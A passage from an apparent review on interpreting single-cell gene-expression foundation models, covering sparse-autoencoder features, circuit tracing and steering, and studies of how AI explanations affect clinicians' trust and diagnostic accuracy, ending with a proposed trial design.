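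To help the doctor check what the gene list explains, the laboratory's report should name the output, which might be the patient's result, a cell's weight or an embedding. It should also name the reference input and show whether each gene raised or lowered the output. If the list changes substantially when the laboratory uses an average healthy monocyte as the reference instead of an empty profile, the doctor should not give much weight to the order of the genes.

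The doctor could not tell from the list how the genes work together, whether the result would have been the same without one of them, or whether any of them contributes to the disease. LRP and integrated gradients might also produce different lists for the same patient, and the doctor could not know which was more faithful to the model. The list also cannot replace evidence that the model is accurate in other patients.

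Filling some of these gaps is up to the laboratory. Pathologists who use AI to read tissue images face similar problems, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends testing explanations by inserting and deleting parts of the input and by comparing the explanations across scanners and staining conditions. For gene expression, the laboratory could compare explanations across sequencing machines and sample preparation methods. It could also delete the listed genes from each patient's expression profile and print the change in score beside the list.

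## Finding biological concepts inside the models with sparse autoencoders

If an attribution method identifies CDK1, CDC20 and TOP2A as important, a biologist will think of cell division, but the list doesn't show whether the model represents cell division as a concept or uses each gene separately. Researchers have therefore started looking for concepts in a model's activations, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

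### Why one neuron stands for several concepts

The simplest approach, naming each neuron (each of the 512 numbers in one of scGPT's vectors), rarely works because a neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron in a language model that responds to both Japanese city names and gene names.

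The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model with more concepts than neurons can give each concept its own direction, a particular combination of neurons. Suppose a model has two neurons and three concepts, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second concept is present, with a strength of 2, the neurons' values are −1 and 1.74. The first neuron's value is not zero even though the first concept is absent, so that value alone is misleading. Multiplying the two values by the matching entries of each direction and adding the results gives −1, 2 and −1, which correctly identifies the second concept.

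If the first two concepts are both present with a strength of 2, the same comparison gives only 1 for each. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are active at once, which is a reasonable assumption for cells, since no cell runs every biological process at the same time.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The directions are unknown in a real model, so the autoencoder has to learn them. In the version that most of these studies use, called TopK, the calculation for an activation vector x is

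h = W_enc(x − μ) + b
z = the k largest entries of h, with all the others set to 0
x̂ = W_dec z + μ

μ is the average activation vector. The encoder, W_enc, turns the vector into a much longer list of feature strengths, h. After this list is cut to k features, the decoder, W_dec, uses them to approximate the original vector. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training adjusts both matrices and b to minimise the squared error, ‖x − x̂‖².

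For scGPT, x has 512 numbers, h has 2,048 and k is 32, so fewer than 2% of the features are active for any one vector. Without this limit, a dictionary larger than the input could copy every vector perfectly without separating it into meaningful parts. The limit favours directions that are useful across many genes and cells. But the error formula uses no biological information, so someone has to work out afterwards what, if anything, each feature represents biologically.

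In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on simulated data, where the true variables were available for comparison, before applying them to pretrained single-cell models. In real cells the true variables are unknown, and most of the disagreements below stem from how researchers label features without them.

### An atlas of Geneformer and scGPT

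The largest collection of features comes from Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, published in March. Kendiukhov trained a separate autoencoder for every layer of both models:

| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Numbers in each vector | 1,152 | 512 |
| Features in each layer's dictionary | 4,608 | 2,048 |
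| Features kept per vector (k) | 32 | 32 |
| Mean variance explained | 81.7% | 90.2% |
| Active features, all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Active features matching a database | 52.4% | 31.0% |

Variance explained measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the vectors. For scGPT, the squared error averaged 9.8% of the total variation. For Geneformer, it was almost twice that and was highest in the last layer. The two columns are not a fair comparison of the models, because Kendiukhov trained the Geneformer dictionaries on K562 leukaemia cells and the scGPT ones on immune, kidney and lung cells.

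To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most strongly and tested whether they overlapped with known gene sets more than chance would predict. The gene sets came from five databases, including TRRUST and STRING. For example, a Geneformer feature that responds most to CDK1, CDC20, DLGAP5 and PBK was labeled cell division. The procedure was automatic, and no expert reviewed the labels.

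A match is a fairly loose standard. Geneformer's labelled features have about eight significant matches each, so many of them have no single obvious name. Genes that rise and fall together often belong to the same pathway, so a feature could also get a label by picking up correlations already present in the raw data. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* reports that in another model, AIDO.Cell, about 64% of the autoencoder's features matched Gene Ontology terms, compared with about 34% of the raw activations, so the autoencoder does seem to make a model easier to label. However, Zhang and colleagues found with matched controls that features like these can reflect how common a gene is in the data.

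Kendiukhov also makes two claims about scale that the method partly guarantees. The first is that Geneformer packs at least 82,525 concepts into 1,152 dimensions. That total is summed across 18 dictionaries, each of which Kendiukhov set to 4,608 features, and it counts a concept again whenever it reappears in another layer. The second is that 99.8% of Geneformer's features are invisible to singular value decomposition, a linear method closely related to PCA. The comparison used only the top 50 axes per layer, so nearly all of the 4,608 features would fail to match an axis whatever the model contained.

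### Do the features affect the output?

Kendiukhov switched off 50 well-labelled features in layer 11 of Geneformer, one at a time, and measured the change in the model's predictions. The change was larger for genes that matched the feature's label than for other genes, with a median ratio of 2.36. For the top feature, which concerns cell differentiation, the ratio was 114.5.

This shows that Geneformer uses the features, but the ratio is less impressive than it looks. A feature is labeled by the genes whose vectors activate it most, and switching it off directly changes only the vectors in which it was active, so some preference for those genes is built into the test. The record ratio is also high largely because the feature had a tiny effect on other genes. It changed its own genes' scores by only 0.208, whereas a feature for cell division changed its genes' scores by 2.799 but had a ratio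 of 7.6 because it also affected other genes.

In scGPT, the median ratio was 0.98, so switching off a feature affected its own genes no more than others. Kendiukhov attributes this to the test giving every gene the same expression value, because the original values had not been saved. Repeating the test with real values would settle this fairly easily.

### The test of regulatory knowledge

The phrase "minimal regulatory logic" in the atlas's title is based on a gene-silencing test similar to the one Kendiukhov had used on attention weights. It covered 100 genes in K562 cells, with 20 cells per gene, and 48 of the genes were transcription factors listed in TRRUST. Kendiukhov looked for features whose activation changed, then checked whether their top genes included more of the silenced factor's known targets than expected.

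Silencing changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes, so Geneformer's activations do reflect a change in the cell. But the features matched the known targets for only three of the 48 factors, or 6.2%, well below the 30% goal Kendiukhov had set.

K562 cells are all of one type, which might have limited what the autoencoder could learn. Kendiukhov retrained it on a mixture of K562 cells and cells from three tissues, and the count rose from three factors to five, none of which was among the original three. Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer, not in the autoencoder. It is equally plausible that both counts are mostly noise, in which case they provide little evidence about where the limit lies.

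The test may also have been too weak to find much. On average, only 2.5 features responded to each silenced gene, and with 20 top genes per feature, the test could look for targets among only about 50 genes. If TRRUST lists ten targets for a factor, most of them could easily fall outside those 50 even if Geneformer represented every link. Kendiukhov did not try the test on a simulated network with known links, which would have shown what it could detect. He ran it only on Geneformer, so it provides no evidence about scGPT. The result agrees with the attention studies, but on its own it is weak evidence about what these models lack.

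### Asking an immunologist

Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) took more care with the labels in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*. They trained autoencoders on whole-cell embeddings from scGPT and scVI, using two large collections of immune cells, and called the resulting features "concepts".

To find the genes behind a concept, they took a cell that activates it strongly and found the cell with the most similar embedding that does not activate it at all. They then replaced the first cell's genes with the second cell's values, one gene at a time:

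aₗ = c(x) − c(x with gene l taken from the similar cell)

Here c is the activation of the concept. If it falls from 2.0 to 1.4 when gene l changes, that gene scores 0.6. The method averages these scores over ten cells, each compared with three similar ones. Because the replacement values come from a similar real cell, the method avoids the artificial empty profile that causes problems for integrated gradients, although a cell with a single swapped gene may still be unrealistic. Removing the top genes on this list reduced the concept's activation more than removing the top genes from a differential expression test. This is direct evidence that the list is faithful to the concept, and the atlas's top-20 lists have no such evidence behind them.

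An immunologist then examined 40 concepts and 40 neurons without being told which were which. The concepts were easier to interpret in both models. In some cases the immunologist's label was much more specific than the automatic one. For a concept in scVI with high scores for GZMB and CD74, the automatic label was "positive regulation of immune response", while the immunologist suggested plasmacytoid dendritic cells, a rare type of immune cell, and noted that some of the genes did not fit.

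Only one expert interpreted the concepts, so we don't know whether other specialists would agree on the labels. Nearly half of the concepts had no interpretation from either the expert or the software. Gaps in the databases explain part of this, since 270 of scGPT's 1,200 input genes and 5,113 of scVI's 8,000 have no listed biological process. Some concepts may represent biology that nobody has described yet and others may be statistical artifacts, but neither method can distinguish the two.

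### Would another autoencoder find the same concepts?

A label is of little use if the feature disappears when someone repeats the training. Claye and colleagues cite earlier work showing that autoencoders trained from different random starting points can learn different features. They examined a related problem by training one autoencoder on each of their two cell collections and pairing the most similar concepts.

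Some pairs matched well, and a few had the same interpretation despite sharing few or no top genes. The match was better for scVI than for scGPT, but the scGPT comparison was unusually hard because the inputs from the two collections had only 250 genes in common. The test therefore can't separate instability in the autoencoder from differences in the data. Training several autoencoders on the same cells would do so, and a laboratory should take this step before naming any concept in a report.

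### Linking features into a computation

Hosokawa and colleagues at the University of Tokyo used transcoders to try to trace how the model gets from genes to a label, which naming features does not explain. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the output of a layer's feed-forward network from that network's input, rather than to rebuild the input. Its features can therefore stand in for part of the model's computation.

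The contribution of feature i in one layer to feature j in a later layer is

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is the direction it writes and eⱼ is the direction that feature j reads. If zᵢ is 3 and the product of the two directions is 0.4, the contribution is 1.2. The product is the same for every cell, and only the activation changes. Attention can also carry a contribution from one token to another, so the full calculation includes the attention weights. Following the largest contributions backwards gives a circuit.

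They trained transcoders on a 410-million-parameter version of Cell2Sentence, using heart cells. In one cell that the model correctly labelled as an endothelial cell, which lines blood vessels, the circuit included strong contributions from VWF, PTPRB and SPARCL1, all genes closely associated with endothelial cells. However, the group found these genes by focusing on features that respond to gene names and setting aside many that respond to other text in the prompt. They also traced a feature that was active just before the answer, rather than the score for the answer. They did not switch off the circuit to see whether the label changed, so it remains a plausible but untested account of how the model reached that label.

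The transcoders were also a poor substitute for the model's feed-forward networks. Replacing all of those networks with transcoders raised the model's prediction loss from 2.48 to 4.63, while removing them altogether raised it to 12.67. With the transcoders, the probability the model typically assigned to the correct next token fell from about 8% to 1%. A circuit found in the substitute may therefore differ from the one in the model that a laboratory would use.

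The group examined 20 random features and could link seven to particular genes or gene families. Because Cell2Sentence reads gene names as text, several of the others responded to fragments of spelling, such as "BL" in both ABLIM1 and ABL1, or a "2" at the end of a gene's name.

*Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) linked features by switching off one at a time and recording which features in later layers changed. This produced 96,892 links across Geneformer and scGPT. How biological the links looked depended heavily on which features were switched off. With well-labelled features in Geneformer, 52% of the links joined features that shared a database term. With randomly chosen features, 22% to 26% did, compared with about 8.5% by chance.

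The links hardly predicted what happens in real cells. They gave the right direction of change for 52.08% of gene pairs in the K562 silencing data, compared with 52.06% expected by chance. Chance is above 50% here because both predictions and results lean towards decreases. If 85% of predictions and 55% of results are decreases, they will agree 53.5% of the time even if they are unrelated (0.85 × 0.55 + 0.15 × 0.45). Links with direct laboratory evidence that the factor binds near its target did slightly better, at 0.89 percentage points above chance. Geneformer may contain a little information about real regulation, but far too little to guide a decision about a single gene.

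### Unlabelled hubs and unexpected steering

Starting from labelled features could also hide the ones that matter most. Kendiukhov checked this in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) by tracing all 4,065 features that were active often enough in layer 5 of Geneformer. Of the 20 features with the most links, eight (40%) had no label. This is close to the 46% of all the features that had no label, so the most connected ones were not unusual, although Kendiukhov presents the result as striking. Still, an explanation that mentions only labelled features will leave out some of the most influential ones.

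The same study tested steering, which means changing a feature's strength to push the model's output in a chosen direction. Kendiukhov took 14 features that were more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones and amplified each fivefold in immature cells. All three features in the last layer pushed every cell towards maturity, although the shifts were tiny, at 0.001 to 0.0025 on a similarity scale from −1 to 1.

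Nine of the other 11 features pushed cells away from maturity on average, even though they were more active in mature cells. A developer who had labelled them "maturity" because of that activity would have predicted the opposite effect. So a feature's association with a cell state poorly predicts its effect inside the model, and developers should test that effect before relying on the label.

### Finding and removing batch signals

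Reducing batch effects is probably the most promising use of sparse autoencoders for a clinical developer. Pedrocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, trained autoencoders on scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer and found that the models had features for both biological and technical signals before any fine-tuning. They then intervened on features to reduce unwanted technical effects while preserving the main biological signal. Intervening is a more useful check than matching features to a database, because it tests whether changing a feature has the intended result.

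An earlier version of the study, which covered scGPT and scFoundation, reported that many features captured cell types across several studies but often failed to unify them into one general representation. A feature that appears to represent "T cell" may therefore work less well on samples from a new hospital.

A developer could look for technical features by splitting the same blood samples between two sequencing machines and comparing the activations. Using the same samples keeps the developer from mistaking a disease feature for a batch signal and removing it. Sequencing depth is an obvious technical feature to look for. Zhang and colleagues found that it was the main cell-level influence on the predictions of a transformer they trained from scratch, though cell type mattered more in scGPT.

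Removing one feature may not be enough to remove a batch signal. In Kendiukhov's exhaustive study, switching off three features from the same pathway had only about 59% of the effect expected from the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that they carry overlapping information. If batch signals overlap in the same way, the remaining features could still be enough to identify the hospital. The developer should check whether a new classifier can identify the hospital after the removal, and whether accuracy improves on patients from a hospital not involved in the work. The developer should also run these tests on standard batch correction, which may work as well with less effort.

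### Naming the concepts behind an error

Features could also help explain a wrong label. If the classifier is a linear probe with weights w, its score for a label splits exactly into

w · x + b₀ = (w · μ + b₀) + Σᵢ zᵢ(w · dᵢ) + w · (x − x̂)

where b₀ is the probe's constant. The first term is the score for an average vector, the sum gives each active feature's contribution, and the last term is the part that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Suppose a healthy cell gets a "malignant" score 4.0 above the average. The contributions might be 1.5 from cell division, 0.5 from interferon signalling, 1.2 from unlabelled features and 0.8 from the last term. A pathologist could reasonably suspect that the model had mistaken a normal dividing cell for a cancer cell, but half of the excess score would have no name.

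Any such report should list the last term separately, because an autoencoder can reconstruct 90% of the variation and still miss the part that decided the label. Training minimises the error over the whole vector, regardless of which parts the classifier uses.

Another option is to train the classifier on the concepts themselves. Claye and colleagues did this with logistic regression on scGPT and got an accuracy of 0.86 for seven types of immune cell, barely below the 0.87 they got using the original embedding. For the three stages of cell division, both versions scored just under 0.5, compared with 0.33 for guessing. Some of the concepts with large weights did fit the task, including one that the expert had labelled as an active programme of cell division.

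The classifier can be interpreted only at the level of its concepts. Each weight applies to a named concept at best, and computing those concepts from gene data still takes the whole of scGPT. After any fine-tuning, a developer would also need to retrain the autoencoder or at least check that the old features still mean the same thing.

No study appears to have shown that sparse autoencoders improve decisions about patients. The evidence so far comes from cells, mostly healthy immune cells and laboratory cell lines. A direct test would give developers a set of diagnostic errors from a new hospital, with concept reports for some errors and ordinary gene lists for the others. It would measure how often the developers find the cause of an error and whether their corrections raise accuracy on the next group of patients.

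## What explanations do to clinicians' trust and decisions

Even a gene list that faithfully explains a model's prediction is useful in a clinic only if it helps doctors make better decisions. Studies of clinicians using explanations have tested other kinds of medical AI, mostly those that analyze X-rays, scans and vital signs, so they are only indirect evidence about single-cell foundation models.

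### More trust and warranted trust

Trust is warranted when a clinician follows the system's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) call this "appropriate trust" and recommend that researchers aim for it rather than for higher trust overall.

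Suppose a model gives the right answer for 80 of 100 patients. Without explanations, a doctor accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. With explanations, those rates rise to 90% and 70%. For simplicity, assume that rejecting a wrong answer always leads to a correct decision and rejecting a right one never does.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
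| Wrong answers accepted | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| All answers accepted | 70 | 86 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 78 |

With explanations, the doctor trusts the model more but makes no more correct decisions. At another hospital, where batch effects cut the model's accuracy to 60%, a doctor who accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before would make 76 correct decisions per 100 cases without explanations and 66 with them. A simple measure of warranted trust is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones. Explanations reduce this difference from 50 percentage points to 20, but a survey of the doctor's trust would show an improvement.

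Few studies measure how explanations affect clinicians' trust and decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust. Most of those 57 asked clinicians how they felt, and only six compared clinicians' trust with whether the AI was right.

*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes intrinsic trust, which comes from seeing that a model's reasoning fits the clinician's own, from extrinsic trust, which comes from the model's track record. Explanations mainly support intrinsic trust. The Danish clinicians in the study liked explanations that resembled clinical reasoning, but also wanted continuing data on the model's performance.

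### What the imaging studies compared

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies and reports the most favourable figures. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly. Of the 34 studies that measured diagnostic performance or decisions, 23 reported an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm.

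These counts do not show that explanations improved diagnosis in 23 studies, because the review included studies with two kinds of baseline. Some compared AI plus an explanation with AI alone, which tests the explanation. Others compared AI plus an explanation with no AI, so the AI's prediction could account for the whole gain.

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first without AI, then with its prediction, and finally with the prediction and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap added. The prediction accounted for 5.2 of the 6.0 points gained. The other 0.8 points were not statistically significant and might have come from looking at the scan a third time. Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the heatmap, 31% were changes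 to a wrong answer.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) describes an experiment by Senoner and colleagues that made the right comparison, between AI predictions with and without explanations. Radiologists who saw heatmaps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays than those who saw only the AI's prediction.

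It is less clear whether this gain reflected warranted trust. According to Hatherley and colleagues, experts with explanations were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) appears to describe the same experiment, but reports that radiologists with heatmaps overruled wrong predictions less often. Either account could explain the higher accuracy. If an AI is usually right, following it more often helps on average, even if doctors also accept more of its mistakes.

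Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) tested AI assistance under more realistic conditions, giving predictions and heatmaps for chest X-rays to 45 emergency physicians who were treating patients during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ud Din and colleagues report that the physicians did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. The study does not show whether the heatmaps were useless or the physicians did not need the AI, because the predictions came with heatmaps.

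Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. The extra detail made the system harder to understand and lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, but did not change their trust in it.

The studies in the review were also small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of them as having a high risk of bias. They consider example-based explanations more promising than heatmaps, but their best evidence is a trial with 118 participants who were not medical experts.

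### When the model is wrong

Jackson and colleagues included only studies with at least 30 decision-makers, and their results are less encouraging. Explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, had no effect in six and reduced it in two. In three studies, clinicians who saw explanations were more likely to accept wrong advice, but in two others, explanations of wrong advice appropriately lowered clinicians' trust.

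Only six of the 51 imaging studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI got wrong. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to make clinicians think harder. One showed evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases.

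The clearest experiment on this problem is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). It recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays, and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

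Each participant first saw two cases without AI, and then six with AI predictions. In three of the six, the predictions came from a standard model, and in the other three from a model with a deliberate, systematic bias. Jabbour and colleagues assigned participants at random to see the predictions with or without image-based explanations. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the predictions changed it as follows:

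| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by only 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have added to the harm. At the favourable end of the interval, they would have prevented more than half of it, but more than a third would remain.

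By a rough calculation from these figures, the AI with explanations would do more harm than good if more than about a third of its predictions were biased (4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1)). Without explanations, the limit would be about a fifth. This slightly favours explanations, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the real difference could be zero.

### When two explanations disagree

Two attribution methods can give different reasons for the same prediction, partly because they divide credit between inputs in different ways. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care how they would respond to such disagreements. The study used a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate.

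The clinicians reviewed two patient cases, each with two lists of the three main factors behind the alert. For one patient, the first list ranked the vital sign that later triggered the alarm at the top, but the second list omitted it. For the other, both lists included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

Most clinicians were not worried by the disagreement as long as the alert was accurate. They saw the alert as a reason to examine the patient, and could then find the cause themselves. One senior doctor said that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion, but that a factor without context could make a decision less certain. Another preferred one of the lists because "it fits with my ground truth". This is a judgment of plausibility and does not show which list was faithful to the model.

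All the alerts in the study were correct, so it did not test whether disagreement between explanations would help clinicians notice a false alert. The clinicians' relaxed attitude to such disagreement also makes more sense in intensive care than it would for a gene-expression test. A nurse can measure a patient's breathing again within a minute, but if two methods give different genes as the reason for predicting that a cancer treatment will fail, the doctor has no equally quick way to check.

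### Reasons on request

Clinicians may not want an explanation for every prediction. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 HIV-care staff in South Carolina a mock-up of a tool that predicts when treatment will stop controlling the virus. They report that participants wanted more transparency when the prediction differed from their own judgment. The detailed support comes from one participant, who would look at the explanation if the tool rated a patient's risk higher than expected, but probably not if it matched their own assessment.

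Opening a model's explanation only when the doctor disagrees with its prediction is a sensible way to save time, but it would miss cases where both are wrong. For example, if both expect a treatment to work, nobody would open the explanation and see that the prediction depended on genes that respond to sample handling.

Other participants wanted explanations they could act on. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from lack of transport, that would be the first problem to fix. The tool used LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction to estimate which factors influenced it. LIME does not show what would happen if one of those factors changed in real life. A doctor could similarly misread a gene list by choosing a drug because it targets the highest-scoring gene.

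### Can an explanation justify a decision about one patient?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, think that current methods cannot do this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A doctor who relies on a prediction needs good reason to think it is right for this patient.
2. Current explanations are approximations, and they can be wrong in an individual case without any warning.
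3. Even an accurate explanation shows only what influenced the model. The doctor still has to decide whether that influence was reasonable, and may fill the gap with existing beliefs.
4. So the explanation does not give the doctor good enough reason to rely on the prediction.

Ghassemi and colleagues therefore want doctors to rely on thorough validation of the model. They accept that explanations can help developers look for faults.

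*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical narrative review, adds that a persuasive explanation may raise trust without helping clinicians tell right outputs from wrong ones. The biased-model experiment supports this concern, as do the three studies in which explanations made wrong advice more acceptable.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts' explanations often do not match how they reached their judgments, yet other people rely on those explanations. This is a fair objection to demanding perfect faithfulness. However, with a colleague, unlike with a printed list of genes, a doctor can ask further questions and often knows what kinds of mistakes to expect.

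They also argue that a doctor can combine an explanation with information about the model's training data, accuracy and known weaknesses, so the explanation does not have to justify a decision by itself. This is reasonable, but they concede much of the original argument by saying it, because most of the justification then comes from validation.

Their most practical reply is that design can reduce the risks. A system could make doctors record their own judgment before they see the prediction, or delay the prediction by 30 seconds. These measures might also work without explanations, so a trial would need to test the measures and the explanations separately.

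The argument is convincing against treating an explanation as proof that a prediction is right, but less convincing against giving doctors explanations at all, because an explanation can still give them reason to doubt a prediction. For example, if the list of genes in an explanation is mostly genes that respond to sample handling, the doctor has good reason to ask for a new sample, whereas familiar marker genes are only weak support for the prediction.

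### Does medicine need to know why?

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that evidence of benefit should be enough to justify using an opaque model, because medicine already accepts such evidence for drugs whose mechanism is unknown. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. Doctors had good reason to use these drugs because experience or trials had shown a benefit.

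London added that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this theory was false. If explanations can mislead and a less accurate model leads to more wrong diagnoses, insisting on an interpretable model may cause deaths. *The Allure of Simplicity* describes this view as a consistency argument because it applies the same standard of evidence to models as to other medical interventions.

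The comparison with drugs has limits. A model's accuracy can change when a laboratory buys a new sequencing machine, while an aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital. Drug trials also usually measure what happens to patients, but most model tests measure only whether the outputs match known labels.

A well-known pneumonia example, which London also discussed, shows why this difference matters. A neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The prediction matched the data because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A doctor who used the prediction to send them home could have killed them. Researchers noticed the problem because they could inspect a more transparent model trained on similar data. A trial of the decisions might also have revealed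 it, but only after putting patients at risk.

A slightly less accurate model that doctors understand could lead to better care if they would ignore an opaque model or follow it too readily, because patients are affected by what the doctor does with a prediction. The studies above don't show that this usually happens.

The argument from accuracy is weak for now for single-cell foundation models. It requires the opaque model to be more accurate, but these models have shown little or no advantage over simple baselines on the tasks closest to a clinical test. London's standard would also require evidence of benefit in patients, which these models don't yet have. If a foundation model clearly beats transparent methods in a good trial, London's argument would be a strong reason to use it even if nobody can explain its predictions.

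### From images to gene lists

Neither the imaging review nor Jackson and colleagues' review includes a study in which clinicians used explanations of predictions from single-cell or other gene-expression data. The imaging review did not cover genomic data, and the studies in Jackson and colleagues' review used images, videos, written cases or heart traces. The closest single-cell work is a test by Claye and colleagues in which an immunologist interpreted concepts but made no decisions about patients.

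A radiologist can check a heatmap against the X-ray. If the AI reports a broken hip and the heatmap highlights a label in the corner of the image, the mistake is obvious. A gene list is harder to check, because few doctors know what most genes do, and even a specialist cannot tell from the name TYROBP whether its expression was unusual in this patient. Image explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model even though they are easier to check, so there is no good reason to expect gene lists to do better.

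A list of genes might be more misleading if it includes a few that the clinician recognises. Suppose a haematologist sees 20 genes, recognises two that play a part in lymphoma and knows nothing about the other 18. Those two may make the prediction seem well founded, even though they account for only a small part of the score.

Laboratory values are more comparable to single-cell data than images are. Haas and colleagues showed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff three explanations of a predicted deterioration in heart failure, based on seven clinical measurements. Most preferred SHAP, which shows how much each measurement raised or lowered the prediction. They also liked counterfactual explanations, which show what change in the measurements would have altered the result. But these staff regularly work with such measurements, and the study asked for their opinions without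 testing whether the explanations improved their decisions.

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) gave ten clinicians predictions of whether COVID-19 patients would need hospital care, with several types of explanation, including SHAP. The clinicians followed the model's predictions 86% of the time, although some were deliberately wrong.

Grouping genes into concepts such as "cell division" could make explanations easier to read. Two prostate MRI studies offer some support for this. In one, ten radiologists rated heatmaps and similar methods poorly, while in the other, seven responded well to explanations based on clinical concepts. But those concepts came from established diagnostic criteria. The labels on a sparse autoencoder's features are much less certain, and an easily understood label could make an error more convincing.

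Showing doctors similar past cases may be a better option. A laboratory could present the five earlier patients whose cells most resembled this patient's, along with their treatments and outcomes. A doctor can judge whether those patients were comparable, for example in age and stage of disease, without knowing what any gene does. In one imaging study with 16 readers, showing similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. But the model chooses which patients count as similar, and a batch effect could make it choose patients from the same hospital.

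### The missing trial

A useful first trial would test whether gene lists help specialists to accept a model's correct predictions and reject its wrong ones. Haematologists who treat lymphoma could predict whether past patients had responded to CAR T cells. The researchers would know the outcomes, and no patient's care would be at risk. The cases should come from a hospital that contributed no data to the model's training.

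Each haematologist would read the usual clinical information and record a prediction before seeing the model's. The trial would then randomly assign them to one of three groups:

- the model's prediction alone
- the prediction with a gene list from an attribution method that has passed deletion tests
- the prediction with a gene list that belongs to a different patient.

The proposed trial includes a third group, which sees another patient's list, because any list might raise trust, whatever it contains. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports a similar check, in which doctors saw shuffled reasons for an AI's insulin doses in ten cases and were not told that the explanations were faulty. If another patient's list helped as much as the right one, the benefit would not come from the information about this patient's genes.

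The main outcome should be the acceptance rate for right predictions minus the rate for wrong ones. The trial therefore needs plenty of wrong predictions, including some caused by sample handling, which a gene list has the best chance of revealing. If the model were wrong on eight of the 24 cases each participant saw, its error rate would probably be higher than that of a usable test. The researchers should not reveal which predictions were wrong until the end, so that participants don't learn to distrust the model during the trial.

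Such a trial would have to be much larger than most of the imaging studies. It would need about 385 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the acceptance of wrong predictions from 50% to 40%. But decisions by the same doctor are not independent, just as cells from one patient are not. If each doctor's decisions had a modest correlation of 0.1, the trial would need about 82 doctors per group, or roughly 250 in total. It would also need enough different patients that a few unusual cases could not decide the result.

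If the correct gene lists helped, the next step would be a trial during normal care, since doctors who pay attention to a list in an experiment may ignore it in a busy clinic. The trial should randomise whole hospitals, because doctors who work together could show each other the lists. It should also follow patients long enough to find out whether their treatment and health improved.

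## What regulators require of an opaque gene-expression test

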